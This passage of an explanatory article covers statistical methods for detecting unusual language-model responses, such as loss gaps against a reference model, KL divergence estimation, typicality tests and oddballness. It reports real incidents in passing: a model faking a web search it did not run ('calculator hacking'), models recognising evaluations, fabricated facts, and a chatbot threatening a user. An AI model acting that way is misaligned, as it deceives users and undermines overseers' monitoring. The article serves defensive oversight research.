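# Detecting unusual language-model responses: loss gaps, KL divergence, reconstruction error and probes

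## What an unusual response is and how detectors are scored

Anomaly detection for language models means finding the few responses that differ from a model's normal ones, among far too many for anyone to read. Companies that run chatbots want it for catching faults and misbehaviour. Safety researchers want it for the harder case of a model that behaves well until some condition changes. A detector can use several signals. One is the probability that a second model assigns to the response. Another is how far the first model's internal state lies from its usual range. A third is the reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds the internal state from a few active features out of a large dictionary. A detector can also use the output of a probe, a small classifier trained on labelled examples of that internal state.

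In late August 2025, some people who asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude a question in English may have found a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic traced the fault to a performance optimisation on one kind of server. The optimisation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens (the words and word fragments that make up a model's text) that should rarely appear there. It could also produce Chinese characters or obvious syntax errors in code. Anthropic rolled the change back on 2 September, eight days after deploying it.

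Anthropic's evaluations did not flag the Thai greeting, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read, and two other bugs were causing different symptoms at the same time, so user complaints did not point to a single cause. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process. This test works well for detecting Thai in an English answer, but it would not catch the syntax errors.

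It would also have missed the reply that Google's Gemini gave a graduate student in Michigan in November 2024. He wanted homework help on the problems of ageing adults, and Gemini answered, in ordinary English characters, that he was "a waste of time and resources" and asked him to die. According to CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*, Google called the reply "non-sensical", and the student's sister said she had never seen anything so malicious and so plainly directed at the reader.

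### Four meanings of "anomalous"

People use the word for at least four different things, and a detector built for one of them can be useless for another.

An unusual input is a prompt unlike those the model normally gets, such as a page of machine logs or a question in a rare dialect. The model may still give an ordinary response to it. By flagging such prompts, the operator learns about the users but not necessarily about the model.

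An improbable output is a response that the model, working normally, would almost never give to that prompt. The Thai greeting is a clear example, and the Gemini threat is probably another. Whether an output is improbable depends on the set of normal cases it is compared with, so that set has to be stated. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives a milder example. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, because training had rewarded playful metaphors. A single "goblin" in an answer could be harmless, but the rate was unusual, and a detector that scores one response at a time is unlikely to catch that. A detector that took GPT-5.1's own answers as its standard would have counted goblins as normal.

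A wrong output is not necessarily improbable. Google's AI once recommended eating "at least one small rock per day" for the minerals. Google later limited satirical and humour sites in its health answers, which suggests that the system had repeated a joke from one of its sources. Such systems routinely repeat their sources, so the process that led to this bad answer may have been ordinary.

The last kind of unusual response is a normal-looking output produced by an unusual process. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe "calculator hacking", a case from OpenAI's live traffic in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The answer may well be correct, and a user who reads only that would have no reason to be suspicious.

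### Christiano's statement of the problem

Paul Christiano, then at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), described this last problem in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of extracting knowledge that a model has but its outputs don't show. His example is a diamond in a vault, with cameras pointed at it and a model that predicts what the cameras will show. In all the training cases that matter, the diamond appears on camera because it is there. Then a robber swaps it for a fake between two frames of video. The model still predicts a diamond on camera, but the normal reason for it (light reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms) no longer applies. The picture looks stable because the robber engineered the fake to reflect light in the same way.

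In the abstract version, a function $f: X \to \mathbb{R}$ combines the model with some property of its output, such as whether the model predicts that the diamond will look safe. On a training set $D$, $f(x)$ varies about its mean $\mathbb{E}[f]$. For a new input $x^*$, the question is how much of the deviation $f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$ comes from the reasons that explain the variation on $D$, and how much comes from something new. Christiano distinguishes this from searching for odd inputs, because a model can behave anomalously on an innocuous-looking input and normally on an outlier.

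He also gives examples closer to chatbots. In one, a character in a story answers a factual question incorrectly. The model may lack the correct answer, or it may have it and be writing a character who doesn't. When the text is the same in both cases, any score computed from it alone will be the same too. This is the main argument for looking inside the model.

The word "reason" is hard to define precisely. Christiano wrote that ARC did not yet have an adequate notion of explanation, and that even with one, there was a good chance that finding the explanations would be impossible. In a LessWrong post proposing experiments on the problem, Erik Jenner and colleagues concede that "anomalous mechanism" has no generally accepted definition and that finding a definition is arguably the biggest part of the work. Experimenters avoid this difficulty by building cases that clearly involve two processes,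 then testing whether a practical signal can distinguish them. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) applies this approach to language models. It looks for a signal that an episode departs from the expected pattern, without assuming what triggers the departure, and suggests using the signal to filter out episodes or select them for closer investigation.

### From a response to a score

A language model produces its text one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token it could produce next, and the software draws one at random. Anthropic's restricts the draw to the likeliest tokens, those whose probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.99 or 0.999, to keep nonsense out. For a response of $n$ tokens, the loss is the average negative log-probability:

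$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

Here the prompt counts as part of what comes before each token. Perplexity is $e^L$. A perplexity of 2 means that, on average, the model's predictions were about as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

Averaging the loss over a whole answer can hide a single very unlikely token. If an answer has 100 tokens, each with probability 0.5, its perplexity is 2. Replacing one of them with a stray Thai token whose probability is one in a million raises the perplexity to about 2.28, which is well within the range of ordinary answers on a harder topic. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, the same replacement raises it to only 2.03. The loss on that one token, however, jumps from 0.69 to 13.8, so a detector that scores answers by their least likely token would flag the Thai token even when one that uses the average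 might miss it.

It also matters whose probabilities go into the sum. The faulty servers had themselves given the wrong token a high probability, so a loss computed from their numbers would presumably have looked fine. A healthy copy of the model, reading the same answer afterwards, should have found the token very unlikely. A second model in this role is a reference model, and the loss gap is the reference model's loss on a response minus the loss of the model that wrote it. (The gap is a log-likelihood ratio per token. Summed over the tokens and averaged over the writer's responses, it becomes the KL divergence between the two models.)

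Other detectors use activations, the vectors that a network computes internally for each token at each of its layers. Here the detector needs a trusted set: examples on which the model is known to behave normally. One common method takes the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the trusted activations and computes the Mahalanobis distance of a new activation vector $a$:

$$d(a) = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a-\mu)}$$

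Mahalanobis distance measures how far an activation is from the mean of the trusted data, scaled by how much those data vary in each direction. A small deviation in a direction where normal activations barely vary can therefore add more to the distance than a large deviation in a direction where they vary widely.

Distance is only a proxy for Christiano's "different reason". EleutherAI, a research group, has tested many such scores on quirky models, which are fine-tuned to answer by a faulty rule in some contexts. It fitted its detectors on easy questions and tested them on hard ones. On some datasets, the hard questions changed the activations noticeably even when the model was behaving normally, so a detector can flag a normal response because the question was hard.

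Whatever the signal, the result is an anomaly score for each response, and the operator picks a threshold above which the detector flags it.

### What the detector gets to learn from

Detectors also differ in the examples they need, and much of the apparent disagreement between experiments comes down to this.

An operator can compute a loss or a loss gap without any labels, since these need only the text and the models. The same is true of reconstruction error from a sparse autoencoder, if the autoencoder has already been trained on general text. But choosing a threshold requires normal data. To be 95% confident that a detector flags fewer than one normal response in 10,000, an operator must run it on about 30,000 normal responses without a false alarm.

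A detector that has only trusted examples learns what normal looks like and treats distance from it as suspicious. Mahalanobis distance is the standard method, and reconstruction error works the same way when the autoencoder is trained on the trusted set. Jenner and colleagues define mechanistic anomaly detection as a task with a model, trusted inputs, and untrusted inputs that may contain unlabeled anomalies. Some methods also use the untrusted inputs. EleutherAI calls a detector "online" if it must judge each response as it arrives and "offline" if it can first collect a batch. A batch should help when the anomalies all go wrong in the same way, because it then contains many examples of the same problem. It may not help at all if every anomaly is different.

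With labelled anomalies, detection becomes ordinary supervised learning, and probes belong in this category. Labels are hard to get, though. Nobody could have labelled examples of calculator hacking before GPT-5.1, the model in which it appeared. A probe can be trained on synthetic examples of a feared behaviour, but its performance then depends on how closely the real behaviour resembles them. When a probe beats a distance measure on a test, the result may therefore be due more to the extra information in the labels than to the method.

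### Error rates, and why rare events are hard

The true-positive rate is the share of anomalies that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of normal responses that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged responses that really are anomalous, and it is what the person reading the alarms experiences. The link between them is the base rate $b$, the share of all responses that are anomalous:

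$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{TPR} \cdot b}{\text{TPR} \cdot b + \text{FPR} \cdot (1-b)}$$

When anomalies are rare, a detector with a low false-positive rate can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a model gives 1,000,000 responses, of which 100 are anomalous. A detector that catches 90% of anomalies at a 1% false-positive rate finds 90 of the 100, but it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 normal responses. The reviewer has to read 10,089 responses, of which 90 are anomalous, a precision of 0.9%.

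| False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 90 | about 10 | 90% |

Catching more of the anomalies barely improves precision. A detector that found all 100 at the 1% false-positive rate would still have a precision of only 1.0%. In *The Base-rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) likewise argued that, under reasonable assumptions, the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in detecting computer break-ins.

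One anomaly in 10,000 responses is a realistic rate. In ChatGPT traffic from GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues measured 2.2 turns per 100,000 with signs that the model thought it was under evaluation, 35.2 with calculator hacking, and 322.3 with fabricated facts. The same detector, with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate, would have a precision of about 23% on fabricated facts and 0.2% on evaluation awareness. Another model graded the turns, and its verdicts may be imperfect. But a grader that flags only 2.2 turns in 100,000 cannot have a false-positive rate much above 0.002%, so very low false-positive rates are attainable, at least when a reasoning model can read every response. The low flag rate does not show how many cases the grader misses.

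In the same work, a GPT-5.2 classifier asked to tell tests from real conversations had the opposite profile. It recognised at least 98.9% of the test transcripts in every group, but it also mistook 5.38% of real conversations for tests. Many of these came from users who were trying the model out or wanted help with school assignments. These errors mattered little there, because the aim was to compare how test-like different collections of transcripts were. But someone looking for 100 tests among a million conversations would get nearly 54,000 false alarms.

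Most experiments report the AUROC instead of these numbers. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen anomaly scores above a randomly chosen normal case, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. It needs no threshold and does not change with the base rate, so it is convenient for comparing detectors across experiments. For the same reason, it can make a detector of rare events look better than it is. If anomalous and normal scores both follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 catches half the anomalies at a 1% false-positive rate but only about 8% of them at 0.01%. A detector with an AUROC of 0.99 catches about 33% at that lower rate. Real scores may not follow bell curves, and two detectors with the same AUROC can perform very differently at the strict thresholds an operator would have to use.

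## Theory: why low probability is not enough and what a second model adds

Low probability alone does not show that a response is unusual, because every long response is improbable. If a model gives each token of a 200-token answer a probability of 0.5, the whole answer has a probability of about $6 \times 10^{-61}$. A detector that flagged the least probable answers would mostly flag the longest ones.

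Averaging the loss over tokens corrects for the length of a response, but the result still depends on the subject matter. Suppose a user asks for a random password of letters and digits. A model that does this well spreads its probability evenly over 62 characters, so if each character is one token, the loss is $\log 62 \approx 4.13$ nats per token. (A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural.) Ordinary prose might have a loss of 1 nat per token or less. The password has a much higher loss, although it is what the user wanted.

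The opposite error matters more for safety. A bizarre response can still be probable under the model that wrote it, because whatever led the model to write it also raised its probability. This happened with the stray Thai tokens on Anthropic's servers, and it usually happens when training has given a model an unwanted behavior.

### Why a model's own text looks normal to it

At each position in a text, the entropy of the model's next-token distribution $p_t$ is the loss to expect there if the model draws the token itself:

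$$H(p_t) = -\sum_v p_t(v) \log p_t(v)$$

The loss on the sampled token will be higher or lower than the entropy, but the differences average out over a long text. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024) proved in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* that the loss of a long text drawn from a model converges to the model's average entropy over that text. Their proof requires the non-zero token probabilities to stay above some floor, such as $10^{-10}$, but does not require the text to have stable statistics. Convergence can be fairly quick. If the log-probability of each token has a standard deviation of at most 2 nats, then over 400 tokens the difference between the loss and the average entropy has a standard deviation of at most 0.1 nats.

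This suggests that the loss minus the entropy is a better score than the raw loss. The password's loss and entropy are both 4.13, so it scores zero and isn't flagged. Unfortunately, the score also misses most of what a model writes when something has gone wrong with it. A rare threat might begin with one very unlikely token and be easy to predict after that, and averaging over a long answer can hide that token, just as it can hide a stray Thai one.

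The score is more useful when the text comes from a different distribution than the one used to score it, as when a healthy copy of a model scores a faulty server's output. But harmless mismatches also affect the score. For example, sampling only from the most likely tokens pushes the loss slightly below the entropy of the full distribution.

### The same problem in image models

Researchers working on images had already found that low probability is a poor sign of unfamiliarity. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained an image model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of things like frogs, horses and trucks. They then gave it photographs of house numbers from another collection, SVHN. The model had never seen a house number, so its loss should have gone up. Instead it went down, from 3.46 bits per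 dimension on new CIFAR-10 photographs to 2.39 on the house numbers. (A dimension here is one colour value of one pixel, and each image has 3,072 of them, so the difference comes to about 3,300 bits per image.)

The whole range of scores had shifted, so a few extreme images did not cause this. Two other kinds of model had the same problem, including PixelCNN, which predicts an image value by value much as a language model predicts text. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign CIFAR-10 images higher probability than house numbers. According to *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021), the problem arises particularly when the unfamiliar data are "simpler" than the training data. A plausible counterpart in text is a chatbot stuck repeating one sentence. After a few repetitions the next word is easy to predict, so the loss falls even though the answer is becoming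 more unusual.

A second paper, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019), suggested that the mistake was to treat high probability as normal. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but it turns up only about once in 38,000 attempts. Sequences with around ten tails are individually less likely but far more numerous, and they make up most of the typical set, the outcomes whose average log-probability is close to its expected value. High-dimensional data behave similarly. In a Gaussian distribution with 3,072 dimensions, the density is highest at the mean, yet nearly all samples lie about 55 standard deviations away from it.

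They therefore proposed a two-sided test, which flags a batch of $M$ images if its average loss is too far from the model's entropy in either direction:

$$\left| \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) - H(p) \right| > \epsilon$$

The threshold $\epsilon$ comes from held-out normal data. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images, all batches of ten such images, and about 1% of normal batches. But it failed badly in other cases. For example, with PixelCNN trained on pictures of clothing, it flagged only 1% of batches of 25 images of letters. The letters and the clothes had almost identical distributions of loss, so no threshold on the loss could separate them. The need for batches also makes the test awkward to use for catching a single bad response.

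This test uses a single entropy value for the whole distribution, whereas Mudireddy and colleagues compute entropy along each text. The password's loss is far too high compared with the average entropy of all a chatbot's answers, but normal given the entropy at the password's own positions.

Other researchers blamed the image results on imperfect models. *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests* (2022) lists this explanation as one of three influential lines of work, along with typicality and likelihood ratios. If they were right, better training might solve the problem. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) argues that it would not, because a density depends on how one chooses to describe the data.

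A point's probability density depends on how the data are described. Suppose a factory makes cubes with side lengths spread evenly between 1 and 2 cm. Every cube has the same probability density when measured by side length, but when measured by volume, the largest has a quarter of the density of the smallest, because the same range of side lengths covers a wider range of volumes for larger cubes. A density-based detector using volume would therefore rate larger cubes as more unusual, while one using side length would rate them all the same. Le Lan and Dinh proved that for continuous data with a positive density, some invertible change of description can give each point almost any density. Another makes the density uniform, so neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can distinguish between points.

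Le Lan and Dinh's proof does not apply directly to text, because relabelling a discrete outcome doesn't change its probability. Text has a similar weakness, though, because the probabilities depend on what counts as one outcome. They mention the choice of tokens and language, but wording matters too. Suppose a model answers "yes" half the time, always in the same words, and "no" half the time, in any of fifty equally likely wordings. Each wording of "no" then has a probability of 0.01, compared with 0.5 for "yes", even though the model gives both answers equally often.

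### Oddballness

One improvement needs no second model. It compares each token with the alternatives that the model considered likelier. Graliński, Staruch and Jurkiewicz (2024), in *Oddballness*, start from the game of bridge, in which every deal has a probability of about one in $5 \times 10^{28}$ and no deal is surprising. An outcome with a probability of 1% is strange if the only alternative had 99%, but not if there were a hundred outcomes at 1% each. They wanted a score between 0 and 1 that gives 0 to the likeliest outcome and 1 to an impossible one, and that never falls as an outcome becomes less likely. Their choice was

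$$\xi(p_i) = \sum_j \max(0,\; p_j - p_i)$$

which adds up how far each likelier outcome exceeds the one that occurred. In the two cases above it gives 0.98 and 0. With three outcomes at 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05, the scores are 0, 0.45 and 0.85. The authors' example in text is the blank in "I was born in New ... City", where anything other than "York" is odd. In "I was born in ..., a small village", hundreds of names are individually improbable and none is odd. The random password also scores 0 throughout.

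They tested this on finding grammatical errors, using models not trained for the task. They measured performance with F0.5, which combines precision with the share of errors found and weights precision more. On English essays by language learners, oddballness raised the score of GPT2-XL, a 2019 language model, from 38.9 to 40.5 out of 100. With Mistral 7b, a larger model, oddballness beat plain probability on all six datasets in five languages, by between 1 and 5 points. The gains are modest, and supervised systems scored 57 to 73 on the same English essays. A more practical advantage may be that the best threshold for oddballness stayed between 0.79 and 0.95 across the six datasets, whereas the best probability threshold varied by a factor of 50.

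Those thresholds are far too loose for flagging whole responses. The formula implies that a token drawn from the model has an oddballness of at least $\tau$ with a probability of at most $1-\tau$. At a threshold of 0.99, up to 1% of normal tokens could be flagged, which is five in a 500-token answer. To guarantee that no more than 1% of such answers contain a false alarm, the threshold would have to be 0.99998. Oddballness computed from the writing model's own probabilities also shares a weakness with the loss, because if a bad habit has made a strange token the most likely one, that token's score is 0.

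### The best test between two known distributions

All of these scores ask whether a response fits one distribution. If the operator also knew the distribution of anomalous responses, there would be a best possible detector. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved this in 1933, and the idea is easiest to see with only four possible responses:

| Response | Probability, normal process | Probability, anomalous process | Ratio |
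|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 0.980 | 0.600 | 0.6 |
| Answer in French | 0.010 | 0.300 | 30 |
| Joke | 0.009 | 0.099 | 11 |
| Random string | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 |

Suppose the operator can tolerate a false-positive rate of 1%. If the operator flags the least probable responses first, the random string and the joke use up the whole 1% and catch 10% of anomalies. Flagging the French answer instead also uses up the 1% but catches 30%. Flagging a response adds its probability under the normal process to the false-positive rate and its probability under the anomalous process to the detection rate, so the operator should flag the responses with the highest ratio of anomalous to normal probability.

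The general proof is short. Let $p_0$ be the normal distribution and $p_1$ the anomalous one, and let $A$ be the set of responses with $p_1(x) > k\,p_0(x)$ for some threshold $k$. Take any other set $B$ with a false-positive rate no higher than that of $A$. Every response in $A$ has a positive value of $p_1(x) - k\,p_0(x)$ and every response outside it has a value of zero or less, so no set has a larger total than $A$. Hence

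$$\text{TPR}_A - k\,\text{FPR}_A \;\ge\; \text{TPR}_B - k\,\text{FPR}_B$$

and therefore

$$\text{TPR}_A - \text{TPR}_B \;\ge\; k\,(\text{FPR}_A - \text{FPR}_B) \;\ge\; 0$$

No other detector with the same or a lower false-positive rate catches more anomalies. The ratio also avoids Le Lan and Dinh's objection, because changing how the data are described multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels.

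### What the second model does

The operator does not know $p_1$. Nalisnick and colleagues noted in the typicality paper that ratio tests need an explicit alternative, which may be hard to supply. Le Lan and Dinh cite a proof that no test can beat chance at telling a given distribution from a completely unspecified one. The operator therefore has to make some assumption about $p_1$.

With language models, the writing model itself can fill part of it. Suppose that for a given prompt, it usually follows the normal process but follows the anomalous one in a share $b$ of cases. Its distribution over responses is then a mixture, $w = (1-b)\,p_0 + b\,p_1$. Dividing by $p_0$ gives

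$$\frac{w(x)}{p_0(x)} = (1-b) + b\,\frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)}$$

The right-hand side increases with $p_1/p_0$. So ranking the possible responses to that prompt by $w/p_0$ puts them in the same order as the optimal test, without anyone having to describe the anomalies. The operator only needs a reference model $r$ that matches $p_0$. For a response of $n$ tokens, the logarithm of $w/r$ is $n$ times the loss gap.

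An anomaly is easier to detect when $b$ is larger. If a prompt contains the trigger for a backdoor (behaviour trained into a model that appears only when a trigger is present), $b$ may be close to 1, and the gap then measures $p_1/p_0$ almost directly. For a fault that affects one answer in 10,000 at random, $p_1/p_0$ has to reach about 10,000 before the anomalous part of the mixture contributes as much probability as the normal part.

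Consider a response of 20 tokens with a loss of 0.5 under the model that wrote it and 2.0 under the reference model. The perplexities are 1.65 and 7.39. Neither looks alarming, and 7.39 could easily be a normal answer on a difficult topic. Now compare it with a random string of 20 characters:

| Response | Writer's loss | Reference model's loss | Gap per token | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20-token response | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 30 nats |
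| 20-character random string | 4.13 | 4.13 | 0 | 0 nats |

The random string has the higher loss under both models, so ranking by loss makes it look more suspicious than the other response. Its loss gap is zero, however, because both models give it the same probability. The other response has a probability of $e^{-10}$ under its writer and $e^{-40}$ under the reference, so the writer was about ten trillion times more likely to produce it.

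If normal responses followed the reference distribution, a gap of 30 nats would be overwhelming evidence that a response was not normal. At most a fraction $e^{-c}$ of normal responses could have a total gap of $c$ nats or more, because each such response is at least $e^c$ times as probable under the writer as under the reference, and the writer's probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. A threshold of about 9.2 nats would therefore keep false positives to at most one in 10,000.

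### What an imperfect reference model costs

That guarantee requires the reference model to match the writer's normal behavior, and no real reference model does. The writer may be better at chemistry or more likely to start a list in a particular way, and each such difference adds to the gap even when nothing is wrong. If the reference model's loss is only 0.05 nats per token higher than the writer's, a normal 1,000-token answer has a total gap of 50 nats, more than the suspicious response above.

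Dividing by length deals with that problem, but then a single stray token barely changes the average for a long answer, as with the loss, and ordinary differences between the models could easily hide it. One could instead look for the largest gap over any short stretch of text, or compare each total with those of normal responses of similar length, but neither method has the guarantee of the ideal case.

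The reference model can also be too similar to the model that wrote the response. If both were trained on the same faulty data, they may share the fault, and then the gap is small however strange the response is. A model from before the goblins spread through ChatGPT's answers might have exposed them, but it would also differ from the newer model in many harmless ways. Choosing a reference model therefore means guessing which differences matter, and experiments are needed to test how well such guesses work.

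Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, wanted to recognise DNA from bacteria that their model had not encountered in training. They had a model of the normal data but had to guess how to represent the anomalies. The model's probability alone gave an AUROC of only 0.626, because it depended heavily on the proportion of G and C letters in a sequence, which varies greatly between bacteria for reasons that have little to do with whether a species is new.

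They solved this by training a second model on the same sequences with some of the letters, typically 10 to 20%, randomly changed. The changes destroyed the patterns specific to known bacteria but were meant to preserve the general composition. If both models capture the composition equally well, dividing the first model's probability by the second's should cancel its effect. Using this ratio raised the AUROC to 0.755. A low ratio indicates an anomaly in their method, because the first model represents normal data and the second represents the alternative. With the loss gap, the reference model represents normal behaviour, so a high ratio is suspicious. In both cases, the ratio removes the effect of whatever the two models predict equally well, such as the proportion of G and C or the randomness of a password.

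### KL divergence in two directions

The total gap describes one response. Averaged over everything the writing model might produce, it becomes the KL divergence from writer to reference, and averaging the other way round gives a different quantity:

$$\text{KL}(w \,\|\, r) = \sum_x w(x) \log \frac{w(x)}{r(x)} \qquad\qquad \text{KL}(r \,\|\, w) = \sum_x r(x) \log \frac{r(x)}{w(x)}$$

Both divergences are zero when the two models are identical and positive otherwise, but they can differ greatly. Suppose the writer produces a certain threat once in 1,000 responses and the reference model once in a billion. The threat contributes 0.014 nats to $\text{KL}(w \,\|\, r)$ but only about a hundred-millionth of a nat in magnitude to $\text{KL}(r \,\|\, w)$, because the reference model almost never produces it. So the first direction detects what the writer does and the reference model doesn't, while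 the second detects what the writer has stopped doing, such as refusing a certain kind of request. An operator looking for strange responses wants the first, which is also easier to estimate because the responses in the logs are samples from the writer.

These sums run over all possible texts. One can also compare the two models at a single position, where the sum runs only over the vocabulary. The two levels fit together exactly: the divergence over whole texts is the expected sum of the divergences at each position,

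$$\text{KL}(w \,\|\, r) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim w}\left[ \sum_t \text{KL}\big( w(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) \,\|\, r(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) \big) \right]$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the text before position $t$. Small differences at each position therefore add up. *Testing for Typicality with Respect to an Ensemble of Learned Distributions* (2020) includes a theorem that two distributions with a sufficiently high KL divergence must have typical sets that overlap little. When the divergence over a whole response is large, then, a typical response from one model usually looks out of place under the other.

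### Estimating the divergence, and why one response is a noisy guide

No one can add up all possible texts, so the usual method is to draw $M$ responses from the writer and average their total gaps:

$$\widehat{\text{KL}} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \log \frac{w(x^{(m)})}{r(x^{(m)})} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} n_m\, G(x^{(m)})$$

Here $n_m$ is the length of response $m$ and $G$ is its loss gap per token. By the definition above, the expected value of this average is exactly $\text{KL}(w \,\|\, r)$. If all responses have the same length $n$, the plain average of the per-token gaps estimates $\text{KL}(w \,\|\, r)/n$. With a single response ($M = 1$), the estimate can be far from $\text{KL}(w \,\|\, r)$, and it is negative when the reference model gives the response a higher probability than its writer did.

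Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, measured how noisy the estimate is. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write positive film reviews, and used the version before that training as the reference model. For each of 512 opening phrases they drew 4,000 continuations. The divergence came to 6.76 nats, and an estimate from one continuation per phrase had a standard deviation of 0.16. That figure appears to be for an average over all 512 phrases. If so, a single continuation would vary by about $\sqrt{512}$ times as much, or 3.6 nats, which is more than half of the divergence itself. So in this experiment, a response with a gap several nats above the mean would not have been unusual.

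The noise also matters when developers train models by reinforcement learning, because they often use the KL divergence to keep the new model close to the old one. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) describes two unbiased estimators commonly used for this. The first is the plain log-ratio, and the second, proposed by John Schulman in 2020, adds the term $r/w - 1$, which has an expected value of zero and keeps the result from being negative. According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), OpenAI's InstructGPT used the first and DeepSeek-Math the second. But Schulman's estimator can be very inaccurate, because $r/w$ is enormous when the writer draws a response to which the reference model assigns a much higher probability. In the film-review experiment, his estimator gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54, and numerical problems made it biased.

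Amini and colleagues propose a different remedy, known in statistics as Rao-Blackwellisation, which replaces a random quantity with its expected value wherever that value can be computed exactly. At each position, the plain estimator uses the log-ratio for the sampled token. The new one uses the exact divergence between the two next-token distributions, summed over the whole vocabulary. The preceding text is still a random sample, but the draw at the position itself no longer adds noise. The estimate stays unbiased and cannot be negative, and its variance is never higher than the plain estimator's. For the film reviews, the standard deviation fell from 0.16 to 0.11, about the same improvement as doubling the number of samples. The method takes little extra computation because a model computes probabilities for the whole vocabulary anyway, but both models must share a vocabulary and the operator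 needs access to their full distributions.

This averaging can hide the signal an operator needs to flag a single response. Suppose that at some position, the writer gives a 1% probability to a token that begins a threat, and the reference model gives it one in a million. Both give all the remaining probability to the same harmless token. The exact divergence at that position is 0.08 nats, whichever token the writer draws. The plain log-ratio is 9.2 nats if the writer draws the threat and about −0.01 if it doesn't. The averaged score could still reveal the threat later on, if the two models continue it differently, and it also registers the risk in responses where the writer drew the harmless token. The averaged score is therefore better for measuring how far a model has drifted, but to find the response that contains the threat, the operator also needs the log-ratios of the tokens the writer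 actually drew.

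## Experiments that score a response with a second model

Researchers have used second models to find memorised text, recognise machine writing, spot documents from an unfamiliar field and predict wrong answers. Few have tested how well a loss gap catches a strange chatbot answer. Results from those other tasks are still useful here because all of these methods compare two models' probabilities on the same text, and many of their failures would also affect an anomaly detector.

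### Early uses of a second model

Language models sometimes recite passages from their training data. These passages can look like any other output, but they have an unusual cause, because the model is recalling text rather than composing it. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) searched for such passages in the output of the largest version of GPT-2. They generated 200,000 samples with each of three sampling methods, then had to choose which to check.

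They first tried the samples with the lowest perplexity. Most of the false alarms were repeated phrases ("I love you" over and over), and others were trivial, such as the numbers from 1 to 100. Any decent language model gives these a high probability. So they compared the large model's loss with that of a much smaller GPT-2 trained on the same data:

$$\frac{L_{\text{large}}(x)}{L_{\text{small}}(x)}$$

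A low ratio is suspicious. The smaller model can count to 100 just as well, but it should have less capacity to memorise a rare passage. They also tried replacing the small model with zlib, an ordinary file compressor, and used the compressed size of the text as the measure of how predictable it was. For each ranking they checked 100 samples from the top 1,000, favouring the highest-ranked. This is how many of the 100 turned out to be memorised:

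| Ranking | Plain sampling | More random opening | Opening words from the web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity alone | 9 | 3 | 39 |
| Compared with the smallest GPT-2 | 41 | 42 | 58 |
| Compared with a medium GPT-2 | 38 | 33 | 45 |
| Compared with zlib | 59 | 46 | 67 |

The compressor found the most memorised text, but much of it was common, such as news headlines and software licences. It found only one random-looking string, whereas the smallest GPT-2 found 13. So the choice of reference affected both the kind and the amount of memorised text found.

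Later work often uses a ratio of perplexities instead of a ratio of losses. *Ethicist* (2023) divides the reference model's perplexity by the target model's, and the logarithm of this score is the loss gap. The ratio of losses and the loss gap can rank passages differently. Suppose the target and reference losses are 0.1 and 0.4 on one passage, and 2 and 3 on another. The first passage is more suspicious by the ratio of losses because its ratio is lower (0.25 against 0.67), but the second is more suspicious by the loss gap because its gap is larger (1 against 0.3).

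Perplexity without a reference can rank responses in the reverse of the expected order. *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026) tested it on models that write DNA sequences and found that higher perplexity indicated extracted training data, with an AUROC of 0.833. Ranking by low perplexity, as Carlini and colleagues first did, would have scored 0.167. The exact AUROC is uncertain because there were only 39 successful extractions, but it is far from the 0.5 expected by chance.

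A second early use was to recognise text written by a machine. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, faced the problem that the detector doesn't see the prompt. If someone asks ChatGPT for a few sentences about a capybara who is an astrophysicist, the answer looks improbable to a model that doesn't know about the request, and a detector that relies on perplexity concludes that a human wrote it. Their score, Binoculars, divides the loss by an estimate of how high the loss should be on that text:

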